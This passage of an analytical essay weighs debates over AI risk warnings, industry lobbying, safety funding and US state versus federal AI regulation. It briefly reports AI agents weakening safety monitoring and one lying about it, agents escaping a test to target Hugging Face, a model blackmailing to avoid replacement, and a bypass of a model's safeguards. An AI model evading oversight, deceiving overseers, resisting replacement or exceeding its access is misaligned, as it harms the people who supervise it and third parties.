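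He also said that "strategic misalignment" had never appeared. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be benign over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The cases fall well short of a plan to take over anything, but it is no longer safe to say that strategic misalignment has never been observed.

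A skeptic can concede all this and still have a reasonable case. The agents' misbehavior has so far done limited damage. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, it added that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them, according to CyberScoop. Getting from incidents like these to human extinction still takes a long chain of inference, and leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree widely about it. This is probably the best version of the claim that the risk is exaggerated, but it depends a lot on the next few years resembling the past year, which the people giving the warnings doubt.

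### Warnings as advertising

In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous for general release. By the company's account, Mythos had found thousands of security flaws on its own, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to the model so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

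On April 10, All-In (2026) ran a segment on whether the decision was "serious or marketing stunt." Sacks said that Anthropic had "a proven pattern of using fear as a way to market their new products," according to StationLM's machine transcript, *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026). But he also said, "I'm not saying it's not sincere." He said the company tends to release a model and publish a study of the worst the technology might do at the same time.

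Sacks's favorite example was a 2025 experiment in which an Anthropic model, placed in a fictional company, threatened to reveal an employee's affair if it was replaced. He said the researchers had prompted the model more than 200 times to get this result and called the study "embarrassing to the level of being a hoax." As proof, he said that freely available models had since become just as capable and that he knew of no case of blackmail outside the laboratory.

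His method for finding the pattern was poor. He said he had asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for examples of Anthropic using scare tactics. Such a request produces a list of examples, but it doesn't show how often Anthropic released a model without an alarming study or published an alarming study when it had nothing to sell.

Sacks's point about blackmail is better, though it shows less than he thinks. If a behavior takes hundreds of attempts to produce, it is probably uncommon in ordinary use, and headlines about it can mislead. But an experiment can show that a model is capable of a behavior even if the behavior is rare. In the OpenAI incident that Amodei cites, which came three months after Sacks spoke, agents broke out of a test and targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) has since subpoenaed OpenAI for records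 of what the subpoena calls the "July 2026 Intrusion." The incident involved hacking, not blackmail, and began during an evaluation, so Sacks's narrow claim may still hold, but it shows that alarming behavior does not always stay inside the laboratory.

Sacks did give Anthropic credit for its warning about Mythos. He thought it was "more on the real side," because a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding flaws in code. He expected Chinese open models to catch up in about six months and urged companies to use that time to fix their software. The British agency dated the rise in attacks to September, five months later, and said that attackers were using cheap open models as well as illicitly resold access to other models. Sacks seems to have been about right, both in taking the warning seriously and in doubting that doomsday would follow.

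His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya called the episode "mostly theater." In February 2019, when Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, the company held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of spam and misinformation. It then released the model in stages over several months and saw no great harm follow. Palihapitiya also said that a company that really feared disaster would have given Mythos to airlines and nuclear reactor operators. This point is not very strong, because an airline mostly depends on Microsoft or Google to fix flaws in their own software, and both had access.

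Rivals and academic critics agreed with Palihapitiya. Sam Altman called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Altman competes with Anthropic for the same customers, so his claims deserve the same skepticism he applied to Anthropic's. Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that some of the same people have repeated since GPT-2. Marcus notes that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement, and that about two months later the company was selling access to the model with some safeguards added.

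The comparison with GPT-2, however, fits poorly with the claim that the warnings are marketing. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, which is another sign that Amodei and his colleagues were worried before they had a commercial motive. GPT-2 does suggest that they can be too quick to see danger, which is a good but separate reason to discount their warnings.

Anthropic's growth is also weak evidence for or against the claim that its warnings are a sales pitch. Its annualized revenue had reached $30 billion by April, and the *All-In* hosts attributed this mainly to businesses buying a tool that writes code well. A frightening announcement about that tool may have helped sales, but it is hard to tell because the same skill made Mythos both frightening and useful.

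### Telling a sincere warning from a promotional one

A warning is better evidence of a company's beliefs when a company interested only in sales would not have given it. One clue is the subject of the warning. "Our model might blackmail your staff" is a worse advertisement to software buyers than "Our model finds flaws that experts missed for decades", even if it also makes the model sound clever. By this test, the blackmail study, which Sacks likes least, is better evidence of sincerity than the warning about software flaws, which he believed.

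Delaying a model can also be evidence that a company believes its own warnings, because the company loses sales and gives competitors time. Brad Gerstner, an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, argued roughly this on *All-In*. He said Anthropic could simply have released Mythos to get further ahead, though he admitted that he had suspected the company of regulatory capture at other times. But the publicity from a short delay can earn back the lost sales. Gerstner described a 100-day period for repairs, and a version of the model was on general sale before 100 days had passed. Anthropic would say that its safeguards made the earlier release safe, and Marcus would say that the danger ended when it was time to make money. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what the safeguards could stop.

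On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or its safeguarded version, Fable 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company responded by shutting off both models for everyone. Earlier that month, Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public. Officials told the company that they had acted after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's publicity, saying that if a company calls its product a munition often enough, "eventually a government takes you at your word." The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced by Willison (2026).

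This episode is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because Anthropic did not choose the loss it suffered. It called the order a misunderstanding, argued that the flaw was narrow, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do similar things. Some observers thought the administration was punishing the company for an earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, in which case the warnings may have been only a pretext.

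Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence. By September it knew that frightening language could get its products taken off the market, yet Amodei said that month that a swarm of agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. A firm that used fear only to sell would have had a reason to tone it down. Anyone can also check his forecast in September 2027, and advertisers usually avoid claims that can be checked that way. But investors did not seem to mind the warnings. In November, the company made the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press.

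*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks preferred product liability to a system of government approval. Sacks also challenged the companies to slow down alone, which would be a stricter test of their beliefs because it would require a sacrifice. Anthropic has arguably moved the other way. By Trent's account, in February it dropped a commitment to pause on its own, on the ground that less careful companies would take the lead. That reasoning may be correct, but a skeptic can fairly point out that it also lets Anthropic avoid the sacrifice.

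By August, Amodei was defending the way Anthropic talks about risk, which the investor Gavin Baker had criticized on *All-In*, in a long post on X, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Such a post can't do much to settle whether the company's warnings are sincere, because a cynical executive would also write it.

### The distraction claim, premise by premise

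AI-ethics critics instead call talk of an AI doomsday a distraction. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* compared it to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention from the real issues. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI researcher, called it a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. El Louadi, following Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, says such talk hides the growing power of a few companies that control most of the world's computing.

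Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument from such statements:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation;
   - it leads companies to frame public debate around future risks;
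   - it leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so are tobacco and energy executives, who usually play down the risks of their industries. There is little evidence that companies steer debate toward future risks, and a company that did so might frighten people into regulating it. Politicians can also still act on present harms. In 2024, Governor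 Newsom vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk but signed several about deepfakes.

They conclude that the premises are largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. A team that spends its time cleaning biased data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe. One author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the authors are not neutral. Their reasoning is easy to check, however, and is weakest on causes. ChatGPT may well be the simpler explanation for the investment boom, but the warnings could still have contributed.

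Events since 2023 have also weakened one version of the claim, the *Nature* editorial's argument that fear of an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry." Sacks, by contrast, has accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about a frenzy of state regulation. California and New York have since passed laws about catastrophic risk, which supports Sacks on this point. A critic could still reply that these are the wrong laws, and that companies accept duties to report on distant dangers to avoid stricter rules about competition and privacy. El Louadi makes a similar argument but does not show that any particular antitrust or privacy measure failed for that reason.

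### What frightening headlines did to readers

Some versions of the distraction claim are about ordinary people, which makes them easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to select favorable results later. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

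Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers took real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed two things, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

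The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading none. The adjusted P value accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
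| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised people's worry about existential risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. Participants in the second study rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third study. Based on a calculation from the published figures, a real drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would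 be hard to reconcile with the third study. People in every group of that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But it covers only a single sitting with five headlines, before the incidents of 2026. Someone who reads about extinction every week for two years might react differently.

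### Legislatures, funders and newsrooms

A survey participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, a foundation has a limited budget, and an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story inside. An institution could therefore neglect present harms even if everyone in it cared about them as much as before. The experiment could not detect this, since its participants never had to give up one story to read another.

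Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence that institutions have not neglected present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and public interest in AI ethics and funding for ethics organizations held steady or grew as talk of existential risk increased. Attention to present harms might still have grown faster without that talk. To find out, a researcher could compare legislatures that took up a bill on catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not, and count the laws each passed on deepfakes or biased hiring. A researcher could also check whether money for safety came out of ethics budgets or from donors who would never have given to ethics.

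One law could also serve both concerns in some cases. Price points out that a regulator has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, and that decisions made now may limit what people can do later. Outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, for example, could help expose discriminatory systems as well as dangerous ones. A licensing rule that applies only to the largest models would do much less for someone wrongly refused a loan because of a small model's output.

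### Who pays the safety groups

The claim about donors has some basis, since a few rich people pay for a large share of AI safety work. The biggest funder has been Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, in which Moskovitz took part, so some of the money behind safety advocacy has come from people with a stake in the company that warns most loudly about AI risk.

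Donors can influence groups without telling them what to say, by funding people who already agree with them. If ten organizations share a donor, their joint letter should count for less than ten independent opinions, though it may still be right. The same goes for industry groups that depend on a few investors. It also matters whether the donor is a philanthropist acting on a theory or a competitor with a product to sell. OpenAI said in 2025 that it suspected competitor funding.

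That August, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from OpenAI on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, was subpoenaed too. It had worked on SB 53 and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about the bill, which was still before the legislature, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). It also asked for any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode, and any communications with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to a press report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. Calvin said that no such documents existed.

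OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included groups outside AI safety, such as the San Francisco Foundation, which had objected to OpenAI's use of assets it had built up for charitable purposes. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that if OpenAI had asked whether Elon Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish." Instead, he said, it had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

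*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. Kwon said that Encode had taken Musk's side in a lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he added that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only sent comments about harmonizing it with other standards. One of those comments asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements.

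Kwon's question was fair. Musk owns a competing AI company, and a group that secretly took a competitor's money to lobby against OpenAI would have misled legislators about whom it represented. But OpenAI had produced little evidence of such funding, and it did not need Calvin's messages about SB 53 or Johnston's contacts with journalists to find out who paid them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. Encode replied that it would hand over nothing because Musk did not fund it. According to Calvin, OpenAI had not responded by October 10, 2025.

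## The claim that the industry is buying freedom from regulation, and its reply

OpenAI said it sent its subpoenas partly to learn who was paying its critics. Those critics ask the same question about the companies and investors who oppose AI rules. A common answer is that the industry is buying impunity for harm its products do. People who say this often combine three accusations: that developers are racing recklessly, that the industry lobbies the way tobacco and cryptocurrency companies did, and that it uses the language of safety to avoid binding rules.

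The accusation that developers are reckless comes mainly from safety advocates. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) extends it to governments. Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country can make itself secure by dropping safety rules and dominating AI, and argues that a race without guardrails "breeds shared danger."

Watchdogs that follow money in politics make the comparison with crypto. The writer Molly White, who tracks both industries' political spending, says AI is following crypto's playbook "with the same operatives running both campaigns." The comparison with tobacco comes more often from academic researchers, who point to how cigarette companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The accusation about safety language comes mainly from AI-ethics critics and scholars of technology law.

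Each accusation needs its own evidence, because a developer could be reckless without spending anything on politics. The accusations are also not all aimed at the same companies. The watchdogs' main target is Andreessen Horowitz, while several of the best examples of safety language come from Anthropic, the developer most in favor of regulation.

### Super PACs on the crypto model

The consumer group Public Citizen uses the term "corporate supremacist" for super PACs that put their business backers' interests ahead of any party or candidate. These super PACs take part in both parties' primaries and support or attack candidates from either party. Their model is Fairshake, a super PAC that crypto companies funded in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as raising a huge amount of money, then using it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome rules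 and to reward friends in both parties.

Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) adds up corporate contributions of $5,000 or more in federal records through the first quarter of the year. Corporations had given $517 million, already more than in the whole 2024 election cycle. Crypto companies gave $189 million of this, AI and other large technology companies $60 million, and online betting companies $46 million.

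Leading the Future had raised $75.1 million, nearly all of it from Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $50 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million. Josh Vlasto helps lead both Leading the Future and the crypto group Fairshake.

These totals are probably too low, because nonprofit groups can spend on politics without naming their donors. They also leave out $65 million that Meta was putting into state-level super PACs to oppose legislators who support AI rules.

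The label is harder to defend than the numbers. Public Citizen says that these groups make their self-interest explicit, and it quotes Leading the Future's stated aim of "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates" in support of "an AI innovation policy agenda." But that is a statement about policy, and someone with no money in AI could agree with it. The definition might also cover groups that Public Citizen does not list. Public First Action supports AI safety rules and works with both parties through three super PACs tied to it, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that its only disclosed donor was Anthropic. Whether it serves a business interest depends on whether safety rules help Anthropic commercially, as Sacks says and Anthropic denies. (Anthropic stipulates that its donation cannot go toward elections.)

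The records show what donors spent, but not what they got for it. If such spending also warns other politicians, part of its effect may be that some bills are never proposed, and there is no record of those.

### How safety measures can weaken regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how a company could use real safety work to hold off regulation. Both are affiliated with a Berkeley center known for research on AI safety, so they are not hostile to the field. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the makers of file-sharing software used its design to reduce the burden of copyright law.

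Wu distinguished between avoiding a law and changing it. Yew and Judge's examples of avoidance include synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records. Privacy laws mostly apply when a company collects or processes information about identifiable people. A company that trains a model on synthetic records can argue that those laws do not apply and that it does not need anyone's consent, because it generated the data. It can also present the method, perhaps accurately, as a way to protect privacy.

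Their main example of changing the law involves evaluations, the tests that developers use to measure what a model can do. It works as a loop:

1. A company makes a voluntary promise that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, it will add certain safeguards.
2. The company describes the evaluations that decide whether a model has reached that level as rigorous.
3. When legislators propose binding rules, the company says that the science of evaluation is too new to write into law.
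4. Companies, governments and universities pay for research to improve the evaluations.
5. The research makes the evaluations look more rigorous, so the voluntary promises look more adequate, and the case for binding rules looks weaker.

Anthropic has provided evidence for both halves of this argument. It has said its evaluations provide "strong evidence" about a model's skills. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, it wrote that the newness of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI made a similar point to federal officials in 2023.

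The two statements are less contradictory than they look, because a test can be good enough for a company policy that managers can revise next month but not for a statute that may take years to amend. This is a fair objection to a law that lists particular tests, but a weaker one to a law that makes companies write and publish their own safety plans, which is roughly what California did in SB 53.

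Anthropic supported SB 53, which the theory of the loop would not predict. But the draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in 2026 fits the theory rather well, because it would have let evaluators certify themselves. Yew and Judge had compared AI evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which had a reason to be generous because banks paid them to rate the banks' own bonds.

Yew and Judge can connect another of their examples to an enacted law. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final act exempts free and open-source systems, except in high-risk and certain other uses. Others wanted the exemption too, so Google's request may not have been decisive. But "open source" is loosely defined, and a company that can apply the term to a product may face lighter duties. Meta calls its Llama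 models open source, although critics dispute whether they qualify.

Yew and Judge's mechanism would work just as well if everyone involved meant what they said, and they do not claim that the companies are insincere or that safety measures fail. Their argument is a good reason not to accept a company's tests as a substitute for law, but it does little to show that the tests are a sham.

### Asking for more evidence

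In 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the government should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems." Marginal risk is the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do without it. Governor Newsom and several members of Congress also appealed to evidence when they opposed SB 1047.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this standard favors delay because the companies facing regulation control much of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Industry also funds much of the research. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have not happened yet.

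They compare calls for evidence to a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three quotations with the subjects removed and ask readers to guess the source of each. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and the congressional letter opposing SB 1047.

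The quotations sound alike, but that proves little, because a person can use much the same words to ask for more proof and be wrong about cigarettes but right about something else. Casper and his coauthors warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as part of one camp. The comparison with tobacco companies also fits developers badly in one respect. Tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on evidence against their product, whereas Anthropic publishes so many alarming studies of its own models that Sacks accuses it of marketing through fear. The comparison fits investors better, because they ask for proof and mostly do not produce it.

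Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Uncertainty about AI's dangers can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce information about those dangers.

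A fairly simple way to test whether people who call for evidence really want it is therefore to ask whether they would support a law that makes companies collect and share it. An opponent could reply that paperwork costs money and that incident reports will later become an excuse for restrictions. Casper and colleagues accept that this might happen, but answer that if the reports persuade legislators to act, they have served their purpose.

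### The industry's reply

Opponents of state AI laws say that they want one set of rules and that critics mistake this for wanting none. The fullest official statement of this position is *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an executive order that Trump signed on December 11, 2025. According to the order, state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups." It describes the United States as in a race with its adversaries and states that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." The industry's super PACs, led by Leading the Future, make the same case for a single national framework, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

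The argument against separate state laws is stronger than the slogan about 50 regimes. A developer releases a model online in every state at once, and training a separate version for each would be very expensive. It is usually easiest to follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which lets one legislature set rules for people who never elected it. If two states made contradictory demands, no single product could satisfy both. A small company that cannot afford to keep track of all the laws may stay out of some states. Any delay for American companies also gives Chinese companies time to catch up.

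Defenders of this position can also deny that it amounts to impunity. Casado wants to keep existing law, which already covers fraud and injury. According to the Daily Herald, the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026 would let states enforce general laws against AI developers to prevent fraud and protect children and consumers.

However, the framework also says that states should not penalize developers when someone else uses their product to break the law. This is the closest the administration comes to proposing impunity. The principle is often reasonable, since few people would blame a carmaker for a bank robber's getaway. But courts sometimes hold manufacturers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen and easily prevented, and many of the worst feared harms from AI involve misuse of that kind.

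Some critics treat the reply as another tactic. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes "a swift and aggressive narrative attack" on AI rules. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around four major AI policy events and found 249 cases that fit patterns of capture. Narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common, though the count can't establish whether that argument is wrong.

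### How different the state laws are

The burden of state regulation depends on how many different things the laws require, which may be far fewer than the number of states. Suppose each distinct set of rules costs a company $100,000 a year. For a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue, fifty unrelated laws would cost $5 million, or a quarter of its revenue, while fifty identical laws would cost little more than $100,000, or about half a percent.

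By mid-2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed nearly identical laws on the most advanced models, and California and New York use the same thresholds. The biggest difference, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), was that only Illinois required third-party audits. A developer that meets the Illinois standard probably meets most of the other two states' requirements. The revenue thresholds also exempt most small companies from the heavier duties.

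The small-company argument is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI. The executive order's example is Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. A start-up selling hiring software could easily face different rules in each state where it has customers. The order also says that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, but no court had ruled by May 2026. Colorado then replaced it with a weaker law that relies on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits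 may have led to the change, or legislators may have decided for themselves that the original law was unworkable.

The administration's proposal does not match this diagnosis very well. Its March framework would stop states from regulating AI development, where their laws are already similar and exempt most small companies. It would leave states more room to regulate how AI is used, where small companies have more grounds for complaint.

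Putting rules only on the businesses that use AI may also make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it to a particular field. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both, and the creator then chooses how safe and how capable to make the system. In the model, weak rules on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, presumably because the creator leaves the safety work to the specialist. Suitable rules on both companies can improve both safety and performance, because each company can count on the other to do its part. The result comes from a simplified game rather than from evidence about real companies, but it is a reason to doubt that regulating only the uses of AI is the cautious choice.

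### From the moratorium to "floor preemption"

After the ten-year moratorium failed in July 2025, the administration tried to limit state laws without Congress. The December order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and to deny those states part of their federal broadband money. It also asked agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws while they received the money. Those grants would come closer to literally buying impunity than anything in the super PACs' accounts, although the federal government would be paying.

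A president cannot cancel a state law by order, as Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, pointed out within days. EPIC is a party to the fight, but its legal point seems sound, and the order itself mostly directs officials to sue, withhold money and draft proposals. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to cancel state laws either.

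The March framework, which was supposed to give Congress something to pass, asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard," but Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the four-page document "thin on details." It recommended privacy protections and age checks for children, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also urged Congress not to create a new body to write AI rules, CFO Dive reported. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, called the framework "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech," as quoted by Common Dreams.

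Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered much more in June. Their draft Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that, in return, developers of frontier models would have had duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes this as making the California, New York and Illinois laws federal. The draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for the federal center that tests AI models, up from a current appropriation of $15 million.

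In July the two representatives turned the frontier part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws and rules for the businesses that use AI. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), penalties would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

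| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | What it would require of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year bar on state regulation | Nothing new |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of federal money | Nothing directly; the FCC would consider a disclosure standard |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Bar on regulating AI development | Protections for children, but no new rule-making body |
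| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year bar on regulating AI development | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection, independent verification |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar on new developer duties in three areas | Audits, incident reports and obedience to emergency orders |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stricter state laws survive; weaker ones give way | A federal minimum that states may exceed |

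The accusation of impunity fits the 2025 moratorium fairly well, since the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. It does not fit the FRONTIER Act, under which a large developer could face heavier penalties than under any of the state laws described here. Support for preemption is therefore, by itself, a poor sign of whether someone wants to escape regulation.

The White House asks for a standard that is both national and minimally burdensome, but the patchwork argument only supports making it national, since a strict national law would end the patchwork as well as a weak one. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. Leading the Future's donors should be willing to accept something like the FRONTIER Act if they mainly object to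 inconsistency. Preferring the patchwork to strict national rules would mean that they object to the rules themselves.

Supporters of strong state laws also have to give something up, in their case uniform rules. Trahan's revision, which she calls "floor preemption," would let states go further than the federal law, so companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective," which may be hard when one state requires better audits and another requires faster incident reports.

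The industry's money has so far bought little in Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and Broadband Breakfast noted that a House with a Democratic majority will take up the question in January. The state laws on frontier models are still in force or due to take effect. This result might satisfy donors who hoped to stop federal rules, but those who hoped to end state regulation have mostly failed.

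### Whether strict rules would hand the lead to China

A survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, conducted on April 3–7, 2026, gives evidence about whether the China argument persuades people, which is a separate question from whether it is true. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that, when made to choose, most respondents preferred "stricter rules for AI, even if it means potentially ceding the lead" to China. Republicans were less favorable to stricter rules than Democrats and independents, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned the risk of falling behind.

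Voters still cared about the race. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters by the same firm, majorities wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive.

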